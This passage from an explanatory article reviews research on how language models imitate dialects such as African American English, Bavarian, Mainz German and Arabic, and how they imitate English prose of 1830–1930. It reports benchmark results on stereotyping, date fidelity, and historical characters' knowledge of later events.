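Dunlap and McCoy also read ten of each model's interviews. Many were about growing up poor in a dangerous neighbourhood. Gemma's included a mother who "worked her tail off at the post office" and a father who was often absent. Llama's mentioned drug dealers on street corners and sirens at night. In GPT-4o-mini's, people left the neighbourhood through basketball or the army. Some narrators took pride in Black history or became mentors to younger people. The same phrases recurred across interviews. The tweets had few such problems, perhaps because the prompt gave the model ordinary subjects to write about.

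The narrators often told these stories cheerfully. VADER, a program that rates the sentiment of a text from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive), gave the human interviews an average of 0.135. GPT-4o-mini's interviews averaged 0.260 and had far more positive sentences. Gemma's (0.146) and Llama's (0.160) were much closer to the human average, so the excess cheerfulness came mainly from GPT-4o-mini.

Real interviews also contain poverty and absent fathers, and Dunlap and McCoy give no matching count for them, so nobody knows how much the models exaggerated. The repetition is better evidence of caricature than any one hardship, because a thousand people from different cities and generations would not keep telling the same story. The prompt may have contributed, since it gave only race, sex and a city and asked for a whole life story. GPT-4's caricatures in the CoMPosT experiments were also strongest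 when the subject was general.

### What native speakers thought of earlier models

Feature counts can't measure whether an imitation offends the dialect's speakers. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) asked speakers of ten varieties of English about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The varieties were Standard American English, Standard British English, African American English, and the English of India, Ireland, Jamaica, Kenya, Nigeria, Scotland and Singapore.

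In the study's first test, GPT-3.5 replied to about 50 informal messages in each variety of English, without being told which variety to use. The African American English messages contained 63 distinctive features, and the replies contained two. The replies had 78 percent as many features as the messages for Standard American English, but only 2 percent as many for Jamaican English. The few dialect features that remained were mostly words, often repeated from the message. Varieties with more potential speakers tended to keep more features, perhaps because more training text exists for them. A user who writes in Jamaican English without requesting a reply in it can therefore expect one in standard English.

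In the main survey, native speakers used five-point scales to rate ordinary replies from GPT-3.5, replies in which GPT-3.5 imitated the style of the message, and replies in which GPT-4 did the same. They rated GPT-3.5's imitations 9 percent more stereotyping than its ordinary replies and thought the imitations showed less understanding of the message. GPT-4's imitations scored 10 percent higher than GPT-3.5's for comprehension and 6 percent higher for warmth, but also 18 percent higher for stereotyping.

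That last figure covers all ten varieties, so it doesn't measure how badly GPT-4 treated minority dialects alone. The rise was 39 percent for the two standard varieties and 14 percent for the other eight. GPT-4 may have exaggerated whatever style it received. Nobody rated its ordinary replies, so we also can't tell whether its replies were more stereotyping only when it imitated.

The raters' comments were mixed. One Jamaican speaker was impressed by how much ChatGPT understood, and a Nigerian speaker was pleased that it answered "like people like me". A Singaporean called one reply's exaggerated Singlish "slightly cringeworthy". An AAE speaker said replies seemed "just a little...off", because speakers of AAE adjust their language to the situation and a chatbot can't. The raters came from an online survey service and mostly lived in Europe or North America, so opinions in Kingston or Lagos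 might differ.

### Bavarian

German dialects pose an additional difficulty because most have no standard spelling. For *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian*, Winkler, Blaschke and Plank (2026) needed Bavarian sentences to train other programs. After trying several models, they chose GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the best dialect of those practical to run, and used it to write 1,500 question-answer pairs. A native speaker checked 100 of the pairs and found that 70 percent of the questions but only 6 percent of the answers were in Standard German.

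GPT-4o-mini got some Bavarian grammar right. It shortened "gewesen" ("been") to "g'wesn" and attached "es" ("it") to the word before, as speakers do. But it also shortened words that Bavarians leave whole and gave nouns the wrong gender. In one exchange, somebody asks whether the beer is cold and the model answers "Es steht's im Kühlschrank", presumably meaning that the beer is in the fridge. In Bavarian, however, the added "'s" belongs to the verb form for plural "you", so the sentence means "You (plural) are in the fridge".

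The vocabulary was also stereotyped. Beer, pretzels, meat loaf and traditional inns came up repeatedly in the Bavarian sentences, but none of these words appeared in the 1,500 Standard German pairs that the same model wrote to equivalent instructions.

Winkler and colleagues then asked 76 dialect speakers to rate ten answers on a scale from 0 to 3. GPT-4o-mini had written nine of them, and a native speaker had translated the tenth. GPT-4o-mini's answers averaged 1.1 for containing dialect and 1.4 for authenticity, while the human translation scored 2.5 and 1.8.

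Participants judged authenticity by whether they would use the sentence themselves, a strict test that helps explain the native speaker's low score of 1.8. Bavarian varies by region, and the translator wrote in the dialect of one area, on the border between Upper and Lower Bavaria. Participants from Upper Bavaria rated her answer higher than those from Lower Bavaria did. The sentence was also one that few people have reason to say: "I kimm mid de Entn klar. Entspann di." ("I can handle the ducks. Relax.")

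The strict meaning of "authentic" also helps explain why GPT-4o-mini scored higher for authenticity than for dialect. Dialect speakers use many nearly standard sentences. One of the model's answers, "I hab's vergessen" ("I forgot"), has only one dialect word, and most participants said they would use it.

The averages are not a reliable measure of GPT-4o-mini's general level in Bavarian, because the researchers picked the nine answers to illustrate different faults and had themselves judged six of them low quality. The gap between 1.1 and 2.5 is only a rough guide, since it relies on a single human sentence for comparison. The grammatical mistakes are stronger evidence because a native speaker can identify each one.

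### The dialect of Mainz

The dialect of the German city of Mainz has far less written text than Bavarian, which has millions of speakers and its own Wikipedia. Bui, Mager and colleagues (2026) tested chatbot models on the Mainz dialect in *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect*. They digitised a 1966 dictionary to get 2,351 words with their meanings, such as "Schimmes" for hunger and "Bitzelwasser" for sparkling water. They then gave twelve openly available models the definitions and asked for the dialect words. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, got 1.51 percent right, or about 28 words out of 1,851.

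The models did only slightly better at explaining the dialect words, with a top score of 6.27 percent. On a comparable test with English words, they averaged 87 percent. Giving them a few examples, or rules derived from other entries, improved the results, but no score reached 10 percent. Using a dictionary from 1966 makes the test hard, because the dialect has been losing its distinctive words and a young person from Mainz might not know some of them either. Even so, a chatbot asked to speak the dialect of Mainz will make up much of its vocabulary or borrow it from other German dialects.

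### Arabic and the newer models

Arabic speakers learn Modern Standard Arabic at school and read it in the news, but talk to family and friends in regional dialects. A chatbot playing a shopkeeper from Cairo or Riyadh sounds like a news bulletin if it uses Modern Standard Arabic. For *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026), Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues had native speakers from 13 countries prepare 3,471 everyday conversations in both forms. They asked models to choose a culturally fitting reply, translate between the standard language and the dialect, and write in a requested dialect.

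Overall, the models did worse with dialect in all three tasks. But the leading models of 2025 could follow a dialect conversation about as well as a standard one, at least when choosing replies in a multiple-choice test. GPT-5 was right 94.3 percent of the time in the standard language and 94.8 percent in dialect, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.2 and 93.9. Smaller models were less accurate in dialect. Gemma 2 9B, for example, fell from 67 to 61 percent.

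Models from the summer of 2026 did much worse on a harder test of Saudi dialect. For *Beyond Fluency* (2026), Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues had native speakers write 31 questions in dialect, mostly about the meaning of local expressions. One phrase literally means "may God whiten your face" and expresses warm thanks. Another looks like "blue the grocery", and tells somebody to run to the shop and come back. Human scorers gave points for each element of the correct answer and took points away for errors, so that

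score = 100 × (points earned − penalties) / points available.

A model that earned 30 of 50 points and lost 10 in penalties would score 40 percent. Average scores were 53.1 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K3, 52.6 for GPT-5.6, 50.7 for Gemini 3.7 and 42.7 for Claude Opus 5.

Misleading or unclear answers, including ones in the wrong register, were the largest group of errors, at 37 percent. Invented facts made up only 11 percent. Three of the four models also switched to Modern Standard Arabic or English when the question called for Saudi dialect, each between five and eight times, while GPT-5.6 never did.

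These scores are lower than an ordinary user's experience would suggest, because the researchers, who work for the data company Perle, revised or dropped any question that a model answered perfectly in a trial. The questions also mostly test understanding, so the scores are weak evidence of how well these models would play a Saudi character. Many dialect studies have the same limitation. *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models* (2026), for example, tests only whether models can handle 20 Japanese dialects as input. Recognising a dialect and writing it are different skills, and *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) tests them separately.

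Tests of dialect writing need human raters who score each quality separately. In *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?* (2026), two raters for each of four Arabic dialects gave separate scores for authenticity, fluency, coherence and formality. With a single combined score, an answer in flawless Modern Standard Arabic could earn a high mark for its fluency even though it contained no dialect.

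### Have larger models helped?

Larger models are clearly better at understanding dialect. In the Mainz study, the small models explained between 2 and 3 percent of the words correctly and the largest about 5 or 6 percent. The difference was much bigger in the Arabic conversations. *DialectLLM* (Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on nine national varieties of English, from Australian to Philippine. Given a conversation, a model had to pick the reply written in the right variety. Accuracy rose with model size and then levelled off at around 70 percent, though the researchers had to guess the sizes of the Claude models, which Anthropic does not publish.

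Picking a reply is easier than writing one, as Oh and colleagues found when they used leading models to produce their test conversations. The models reliably swapped words and spellings when given a list. With grammar, they kept returning to forms that Standard American English also accepts, even when instructed not to, so the researchers had to apply the grammatical rules one at a time. Without a list, the models also got some vocabulary wrong, such as changing "eggplant" to "aubergine" for Australians, who say "eggplant".

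Size made no consistent difference among the models Dunlap and McCoy tested. Llama has less than a third as many weights as Gemma, but its interviews were closer to the human rates on most of the seven features. Because the two models come from different companies and were trained differently, the comparison can't isolate the effect of size. Repeating the AAE counts with the models of late 2026 would be more informative.

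Training on dialect is another way to improve a model. Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026), in *DiaLLM*, trained three small models on about 20 million tokens from 18 national varieties of English, then on conversations that a program had converted into Australian, Indian or Northern British English. Native or near-native speakers compared one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, with its ordinary version. Leaving out ties, they judged the trained version more dialectal in 84 percent of comparisons for Indian English and 87 percent for Northern British English. For Australian English, they did so in 48 percent, no better than chance.

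Painter and colleagues then tried to improve the models further with automatic rewards. In one method, a model wrote four answers to each prompt, and a program estimated how likely each answer was to contain various dialect features. The reward rose with the number of features detected, and a smaller part of it was for keeping the meaning. This method's answers had the highest feature scores in all three model families. But judges who compared three reward and preference methods on Llama 3.1 8B found this one's answers the least dialectal. A separate count also found fewer recognisable dialect markers in them.

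The program's list came from a scholarly catalogue of constructions that occur somewhere in a variety, including rare ones and ones people associate with other places. A model could therefore earn a high reward for a mixture no speaker would recognise. Painter and colleagues had only two human judges per variety, who often disagreed, especially about Australian English, but their result is still a reason to be cautious about feature counts. Dunlap and McCoy avoid part of the problem by treating the human rate as the target, so Llama scores worse for using "ain't" more often than people do.

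Even the human rate is the wrong target for some uses. Oh and colleagues asked linguists who were native speakers which grammatical features a chatbot should use in its own replies, and for some dialects they rejected up to 90 percent of the catalogue. The question concerned an assistant replying to a dialect speaker, and many people want an assistant to use less dialect than they do. For a novelist writing a character from Lagos or Glasgow, that cautious version would leave out much of the grammar that makes the character's speech convincing.

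## How close do chatbots come to the prose of a past period?

Speakers of Bavarian or AAE can judge whether a chatbot's version sounds right, but nobody alive grew up writing the English of 1910, so researchers have to compare imitations of period prose with surviving texts from the time. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) did this for GPT-4o and found its imitations unconvincing. That result is partly out of date, because prose from 2026 models sounds about the right age, though it still differs from real period writing in other ways.

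Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-4o passages from books first published between 1905 and 1914, told it the year, and asked it to continue each passage in the same style for at least 200 words. To measure how old the continuations sounded, they trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on American texts from 1810 to 2009 to estimate when a passage was published. Its estimates for single passages are often wrong, so they compared the distribution of estimates for GPT-4o's continuations with that for genuine passages from the same ten years.

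The guessed dates for genuine passages peaked in the early twentieth century, while those for GPT-4o's passages peaked in the twenty-first. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, with 0 meaning an exact match. It was 0.310 when the prompt had one example of period prose and 0.350 when it had twenty, so the extra examples did not help. Underwood and colleagues don't explain why. The shorter prompt already contained the year and a paragraph in the right style, so GPT-4o probably had enough information. Its training evidently favoured modern prose too strongly for more examples to help.

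One of the passages, from 1913, describes film projectors and then introduces the use of "cold light" in instantaneous photography. GPT-4o continued that cold light "has revolutionized the approach to capturing images under varying light conditions", and went on to wildlife and candid photography. Its continuation reads like a magazine article about a past success, although the 1913 writer was introducing a novelty.

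For comparison, the researchers used GPT-1914, a model with only 774 million weights, trained from scratch on books from 1880 to 1914. Its divergence from the genuine passages was 0.006. It had the style of the period but could not write a coherent argument. It continued the photography passage with collodion, gelatine plates and a reference to page 4, all of which suit a manual of the time, but it also wrote that the exposure "must not exceed one second at least", which makes no sense.

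Underwood and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples. After fine-tuning on about 2,000 passages from 1905 to 1914, GPT-4o-mini had a divergence of 0.002, slightly better than GPT-1914. By this measure, its prose was almost indistinguishable from real prose of the period. But RoBERTa had only learned to estimate dates, probably from coarse features of style, so a passage could sound like 1910 and still contain ideas from a later time.

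### What expert readers could tell

To look for such ideas, the researchers picked 250 passages from the same ten years on subjects that people now understand differently. For example, Alsace was then part of Germany, and doctors often blamed beri-beri, a vitamin deficiency, on a fungus. A writer in 1913 imagined a richly coloured sunrise on the moon, because nobody had yet seen photographs of a world without an atmosphere. The researchers wrote a question that each passage answered and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on about 200 of the pairs, which cost $29.50. They then tested it on the remaining questions, and repeated the process until they had covered all 250.

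Three experts read 120 answers each and judged whether a writer in 1914 could plausibly have written each one. In a second test, new experts saw four unlabelled answers to the same question, one from each of three models and one from a real text, and had to pick the real one.

| Source of the answer | Judged plausible for 1914 | Picked as the real passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 4% |
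| GPT-4o | 64% | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 80% | 30% |
| Prose from 1905–1914 | not rated | 56% |

The experts in the first test found the answers hard to judge. They often had to look things up, and they had to decide how ethnocentric an answer should be to suit 1914, for example. They agreed with each other 79 percent of the time, which is only moderate agreement when most answers get the same verdict. Some answers contained disclaimers about what people did not yet know in 1914, but these did not lower the ratings. Since nobody rated the real passages, we can't say how far 80 percent falls short of the score genuine prose would get.

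Chatbot imitations of period prose may be closer than they seem, because experts also reject genuine prose. In *TimeCapsule* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026), two English scholars read ten Victorian excerpts and ten passages from a small model trained only on texts from 1800 to 1875. They mistook the genuine excerpts for machine text in nine of twenty judgments. One scholar dismissed a passage by Anthony Trollope as "bad writing mimicking a known cadence". The other rejected Dickens over the phrase "brick-and-mortar", which he thought came from the age of Amazon. He also accepted a generated passage about a country parish, commenting "Boring as hell so most likely authentic Victorian." Two readers are too few to give a reliable error rate, but their mistakes show how uncertain a verdict on a single passage can be.

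The second test is more informative because direct comparison is easier. The experts picked the real passage 56 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. When they were wrong, they usually chose the fine-tuned model's passage. In the 128 cases where they chose either that passage or the real one, they chose the model's 35 percent of the time. They rarely chose the passage from GPT-4o, which had only a prompt to guide it.

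Ordinary readers may be easier to satisfy. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compares human and AI imitations of particular authors' styles, with the AI working from prompts alone. The 28 readers with graduate training in writing strongly preferred the human versions for their fidelity to the style, while the 516 college-educated general readers had no significant preference. Imitating an author differs from imitating a period, but a general reader's approval is evidently weak evidence of a faithful imitation in either case.

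### A question needs a speaker as well as a date

People in 1876 disagreed with each other as much as people do now, so an answer can fit the year but not the person it is meant to imitate. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a much larger test designed around this problem. It has 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930, each with a stated context, such as "an American encyclopedia published in 1897".

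One question is how central Thomas Babington Macaulay, a British official, was to the rise of Western education in India. The stated context is a 1922 history by Baman Das Basu, a nationalist physician and historian. Basu gave the credit to Indians, who had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote his minute on education. A government report of 1882 said that Macaulay had been decisive in the choice of English. Both answers are authentic prose about the same events, but the report's answer would be wrong for Basu.

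The texts include diaries, letters, newspapers, trial records, textbooks, novels and poems. The researchers left out well-known authors, whose words a model might have memorised. They added books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and books published in cities such as Bombay, Dublin and Tokyo. To check for memorisation, they removed unpredictable names from passages in 16 of the books and asked four models to fill them in. The models got none right in 240 attempts.

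There are three broad kinds of question:

- 359 ask for a missing phrase, clause or sentence.
- 273 ask for a short passage or a line of dialogue. Underwood and colleagues call this part "generation", and it is the closest to what a user wants from a historical voice.
- 234 test knowledge and inference, including whether a model recognises that nobody at the time could have answered.

### How Chronologic scores an answer

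Judging style separately from content makes sense because small differences in wording are easy to miss. An 1888 medical textbook says of blood flow, "The real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke." A modern model wrote that the "primary driver" was the heart's contraction and relaxation. All the model's words existed in 1888, but "primary driver" was rare before 1960. It also avoids the implication of a single cause in "the real cause."

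For the date score, Underwood and colleagues trained a program on 66,000 dated passages to estimate when a text was written. It gives a probability for each decade from the 1680s to the 2030s. Its error averages about 17 years even on genuine texts, so they rank a model's answer among genuine passages of similar length from within ten years of the target date, by how early or late each one sounds, rather than comparing it with the target year alone.

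If a model's answers were indistinguishable from the genuine passages, their ranks would spread evenly from the earliest-sounding to the latest-sounding. With W for the distance of the actual ranks from an even spread, and W₀ for the distance that samples of real prose show by chance,

date fidelity = 100 × (1 − max(0, W − W₀) / (0.5 − W₀)).

A model scores 100 if its ranks are as evenly spread as those of real prose, and 0 if every answer sounds more modern than all the genuine passages, which gives a W of 0.5.

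The authenticity score uses the same kind of ranking, but with a program trained to tell genuine period prose from imitations by many language models. The program correctly classified about 88 percent of passages it had not seen before. An answer that uses the vocabulary of 1884 but keeps a chatbot's writing habits can score well on date and poorly on authenticity.

To grade content on 520 of the simpler questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares unlabelled copies of the model's answer and the real one. The model's answer passes if it is at least as good. The other 346 questions, including all those in the generation part, need partial credit because an answer can suit its speaker more or less well.

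### The guns of 1861

One of these questions is based on *Notes on Sea-coast Defence*, an 1861 technical discussion of artillery by the US Army engineer J. G. Barnard. At the time, engineers were weighing huge smooth-bore guns against rifled ones, which have spiral grooves in the barrel to spin the shell and make it more accurate. The question is what use the new 15-inch smooth-bores are and whether rifled guns will replace them all. The answer should be a three-sentence paragraph.

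The researchers first ranked six reference answers. Claude Sonnet 5 compared every pair twice, in both orders, and chose the one that suited the context better. A statistical model named after Bradley and Terry then turned these wins and losses into a strength for each answer, much as chess ratings come from games. If two answers have strengths θ₁ and θ₂, the first should win with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ₁ − θ₂)).

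| Reference answer | Strength | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Real answer | 4.33 | |
| Second real answer | 1.40 | |
| By Claude Opus 5 | 1.34 | Close to an engineer's view in 1861, but suspiciously condensed |
| By Gemini 3.6 Flash | −1.61 | Too confident that rifled guns will win |
| From a text of 1873 | −2.33 | British terms; takes for granted guns that were still doubtful in 1861 |
| From a text of 1864 | −3.12 | About attacking earthworks on land, not defending a coast from ships |

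The last two are genuine nineteenth-century prose, but they scored lower than both imitations. To score well on this scale, an answer has to suit an American engineer concerned with ships in 1861, and a real text by somebody else may not do that.

GPT-4o answered that each type of gun had its role and that both would coexist "until rifled technology matures further". Its answer beat the texts of 1873 and 1864 but lost to both AI-written references. Claude Sonnet 5 recorded no reasons, but the instructions for this question include a warning against showing too much knowledge of the future, and GPT-4o's remark about technology maturing shows such knowledge.

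The result gave GPT-4o's answer a strength of −1.65. The two real answers average 2.87, so it fell short by 4.52. To turn such a difference, Δ, into a score, Underwood and colleagues use the curve

score = 100 / (1 + e^−(a + bΔ)).

They set a to about 2.2 so that an answer matching the average real answer scores 90. GPT-4o's answer scored 15.9, which implies that b is about 0.86. On the same curve, Claude Opus 5's paragraph would score about 71, and the weaker of the two real answers about 72. A good imitation can therefore score very close to a real passage on a particular question, even though real answers average 90 over the whole test.

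### How the commercial models did

GPT-4o dates from 2024, GPT-4.1 from spring 2025 and GPT-5.6 from summer 2026. A positive number in the date-error column means the answers sounded too modern.

| Model | Missing text | Generation | Knowledge | Date fidelity | Average date error (years) | Authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 19.6 | 79.1 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 | 27.5 | 11.9 |
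| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 68.0 | 93.1 | 94.2 | −1.9 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 6.6 | 28.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 | 4.0 | 23.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.8 | 60.9 | 98.2 | 76.7 | 14.9 | 27.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7 | 66.6 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 6.6 | 24.0 |

GPT-4o's answers sounded 79 years too modern on average. This supports the 2025 finding, using a different dating program and different texts. But GPT-6 Astra, also guided only by a prompt, was off by just 4 years, so prompting alone can now produce a period style.

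The 4-year figure is an average, so early and late misses cancel out. One answer that sounded 30 years too late and another 22 years too early would also average 4. GPT-6 Astra's date fidelity of 99.3 is better evidence, because large misses in both directions would have made its ranks uneven and lowered the score.

The generation score rose from 26.0 for GPT-4o to 71.7 for GPT-5.6. The difference between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra is far below the 11 points at which Underwood and colleagues begin to regard a gap as significant. To relate the scores to readers' preferences, they had six people choose between pairs of answers. A 10-point gap corresponds to about a 55 percent chance that a reader prefers the higher-scoring model's answer. By that rule, a reader would choose GPT-5.6 over GPT-4o about 73 percent of the time.

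Underwood and colleagues suspect that the gains in Victorian prose are a side effect of reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Before it starts on the paragraph, such a model can consider what an engineer in 1861 would have known. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the newer models also differ from GPT-4o in many other ways.

In *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, Wilkens (2026) had GPT-5 write 1,200 opening chapters of literary novels as if in a given year from 2005 to 2016, and 200 more with no year specified. Measured with embeddings, the dated chapters were as similar to the undated ones as chapters within each group were to one another (0.580). This is weak evidence against the progress on dates, because real prize-nominated fiction also hardly changed over those years, leaving GPT-5 little to imitate.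 The experiment doesn't test whether a model can imitate prose from a year as distant as 1884.

The authenticity scores are much lower, at 23.7 for GPT-6 Astra and below 30 for every model in the table. Underwood and colleagues take this as a sign that all of these models still show the style that language models share. They also advise against giving the measure much weight, because fine-tuning can raise it fairly easily without improving the answers. GPT-6 Astra's score does not mean that only a quarter of its answers could pass for real.

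Wilkens gives some idea of what makes up such a style. GPT-5's chapters used "not" far more often than 258 prize-nominated novels did, and also used "because", "if" and "we" more often. The novelists used more of "was", "seemed", "just" and "ain't". The comparison was of modern fiction, but such small words occur in the prose of any period, and few readers would notice how often each one appears.

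### What still gives the text away

A reader who knows the period can see other faults. Underwood and colleagues report that recent models exaggerate the ways historical prose differs from modern prose. In their imitations of nineteenth-century novels, characters say "thee" and "thou" where they would have said "you", an old mistake known as Wardour Street English, and women are excessively pious. Both faults exaggerate real features, since piety was common in Victorian fiction and some characters did say "thou".

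Imitations can also be more dramatic than the originals. In an 1892 novel set in Alaska, a villain called Yealh-neddy hands over an injured captive and orders, "Cover her and heal her, old woman, against the time I come again." ("Against" here means "in readiness for".) In one of the false answers that accompany the question, he says, "now I demand your healing, lest the sea claim her". "Lest" is suitably old, but the real line is plainer and more threatening.

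Another sign of imitation is that the text describes things without naming them. For a question about an American ladies' magazine of 1871, a language model wrote of sleeves "moderately close at the shoulder, widening toward the elbow", with a frill that "gives a light and graceful effect". The sentence mentions lace, but no dress fabric and no named type of sleeve. A genuine fashion note describes a dress of blue pique with white linen braid and pearl buttons, worn over a blouse of white nainsook, a fine cotton, and finished with Valenciennes lace. Readers needed these names to ask for the materials in a shop. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 5 to find the imitations, it pointed to the lack of specific nouns and the approving remark about the "light and graceful effect".

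The historian Benjamin Breen had a similar problem when he used Gemini 3 to build a game about the novelist Henry James at the Paris world's fair of 1889. In Res Obscura's *How well can Gemini 3 make a Henry James simulator?*, he complains that it gave James the "most expected, surface-level" inner life. In a Paris salon, James reflects that "each whispered remark, each significant glance" forms a "rich tapestry of observation", but the reader never learns what anyone whispered. Breen's test was informal, and most of his prompt was about the game, so a prompt about style alone might have produced better prose.

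Sometimes the speaker describes his own beliefs as an outsider would. Another question concerns what a magazine of theosophy, a religious movement that drew on Hindu and Buddhist ideas, would have printed in 1903 about the soul after death. The magazine's writer simply stated the view that the soul retreats into the germ from which the body grew. A false answer begins "According to Theosophical doctrine" and summarises the doctrine correctly. A believer writing for other believers had no reason to introduce it that way, as an encyclopedia might.

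### How much the stated context helps

A chatbot could get some of these answers right by writing in a generally old-fashioned style and ignoring who is supposed to be speaking. To check this, Underwood and colleagues shuffled the contexts and gave GPT-5.4 the same questions again. A question about American coastal guns might come with the context of an Indian history or a fashion magazine. The model's score fell from 68.0 to 54.3 for generation, from 89.9 to 83.7 for missing text, and from 93.1 to 85.9 for knowledge.

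So GPT-5.4 does use the context, most of all when it has to write a passage of its own. But with the wrong context it still scored 54.3 points, which is most of its original score and twice what GPT-4o scored with the correct contexts. Many questions contain strong clues of their own, since only certain people in the 1860s would have been discussing 15-inch guns.

A request for "a Victorian" gives the model less information than any of these questions, and Underwood and colleagues expect it to produce stilted references to propriety. Their results suggest that naming a year, a country, an occupation and a kind of text would work better.

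### Whose prose the test measures

Chronologic covers one language and one century, and about two-thirds of its questions concern the years after 1880. Most answers are short, from a phrase to a few sentences. Its scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a model would write a whole chapter in the style of the 1840s, or anything in the French of that decade.

Underwood and colleagues left Anthropic's models out of the results because Claude models do the judging. The judges' preferences could also affect the other scores. In a comparison using 90 pairs of answers, the automatic scores matched a human reader's judgment 69 percent of the time. Two readers agreed with each other 67 percent of the time, so the automatic scoring is about as reliable as another person's opinion. Both figures are lower than they would be for randomly selected pairs, because many of the pairs were deliberately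 close.

A high generation score also shows only that a model can produce one suitable answer. A historian might want to know how common an opinion was in 1910, or when a piece of advice about manners went out of date. To answer such questions, the model's probabilities for different statements would have to match those of the period. Underwood and colleagues found no model accurate enough to rely on for this.

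The published writing among the comparison texts comes mostly from educated people, and even the diaries and letters are by people who could write. *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* (2026) argues that models trained on old texts likewise reflect the archives that survive rather than the minds of past populations. A chatbot could match every text in Chronologic and still be wrong about how an illiterate farmhand talked in 1850. Testing that would take a very different collection of evidence, which Underwood and colleagues expect to be very difficult to assemble.

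## Does a historical character know only what it should?

The invented shopkeeper of 1884 blamed a virus for the boy's cough and advised against antibiotics. Any model that plays a person from the past can make this mistake, because its weights still hold what it learned about later times. The most obvious form is stating a fact from after the character's time. *TIMECHARA* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that plays Harry Potter in his fifth year at school and mentions his marriage to Ginny Weasley, which is still years away.

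Later knowledge can also shape a judgment without appearing as a fact, so a reader could check every fact in an answer and find no anachronism. When GPT-4o played an American engineer of 1861, it wrote as if it were settled that rifled guns only needed time to mature.

The model may also avoid claiming to know a later fact but break character with a phrase such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that". Someone living in 1914 couldn't say what people would later find out.

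### Characters fixed at one moment

Novels are convenient for testing for such errors because the order of events determines what a character can know. Ahn and colleagues placed 14 characters from four series, including *Harry Potter* and *The Lord of the Rings*, at particular moments in their stories, such as Hermione at Christmas in her first year at school. They then generated 10,895 interview questions. The table gives GPT-4o's scores on a sample of 600, first with an ordinary prompt and then with the remedy the researchers propose.

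| Subject of the question | Example | GPT-4o | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The character's future | "Who is your wife?", to first-year Harry | 46% | 94.5% |
| A past event the character missed | Did Hermione see Harry receive the Invisibility Cloak? | 74% | 84% |
| A past event the character saw | The same question, to Ron | 90% | 83% |
| Other facts about the past, half with a false premise | "How did you become Slytherin?", to Harry, who is in Gryffindor | 65.5% | 68.5% |

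GPT-4o failed more than half of the questions about the future, even though the ordinary prompt already included an instruction not to mention anything later than the chosen moment. The older GPT-4 Turbo did no better, scoring 46.5 percent, and asking it to think step by step added only two points. Giving it relevant passages from the books lowered its score to 33.5 percent, because some passages described later events.

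The remedy, called Narrative-Experts, has the model identify the book and chapter a question refers to before answering in character, and decide whether they come after the character's point in the story. If they do, the method adds a note to the prompt instructing the character not to answer. For past events, another step checks whether the character was there. These checks are sometimes wrong, which lowered the score for events the character saw. The characters also became slightly less lifelike, falling from 6.26 to 6.02 on a seven-point scale of personality, although the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, seemed to give higher scores to characters who talked freely.

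These results are from 2024. A historical persona would be harder to check this way, because Harry's life is divided into numbered chapters, while for a shopkeeper of 1884 the model has to date every object, word and idea in the question.

A character must also know what belongs to its own time. For *Revealing and Mitigating the Challenge of Detecting Character Knowledge Errors* (2024), Zhang, Nie and colleagues wrote 990 questions with planted errors for nine famous figures. Half contained a mistake the character should have been able to correct, such as a question to Isaac Newton that named the wrong inventor of the microscope. The other half mentioned something the character couldn't have known about, such as Marie Curie. GPT-4o caught 44 percent of the correctable mistakes and 52 percent of the impossible references.

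One answer from GPT-3.5 was half right. Its Newton denied that Curie was a scientist of his time but was familiar with her contributions to chemistry. The real Newton would not have known who she was or when she lived.

*Staying In Character* (2026) tests characters from novels with 1,944 questions they should refuse and 2,442 they should be able to answer. Without the answerable questions, a character that denied knowing anything would get full marks.

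### Shakespeare's smartphone

Newer models are much better at declining to answer questions about modern things. In *CHARM*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) had six models play 20 historical characters, including Shakespeare, Confucius and Don Quixote, and asked them about 30 modern concepts. One question was "Do you know what a smartphone is?" In a separate run, the model had to say what it usually did when its smartphone battery died. The options were four ordinary answers and "I cannot answer that question".

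Han and colleagues also asked the characters about modern people and fictional ones. For example, they asked Shakespeare whether he knew Beth Harmon, the chess player in the television series *The Queen's Gambit*, and who had taught her the game. The table shows how often each model denied knowing the thing or person but then picked one of the ordinary answers.

| Model | Modern things | Modern people and characters |
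|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0% | 60.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.2% | 30.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.0% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5% | 87.8% |

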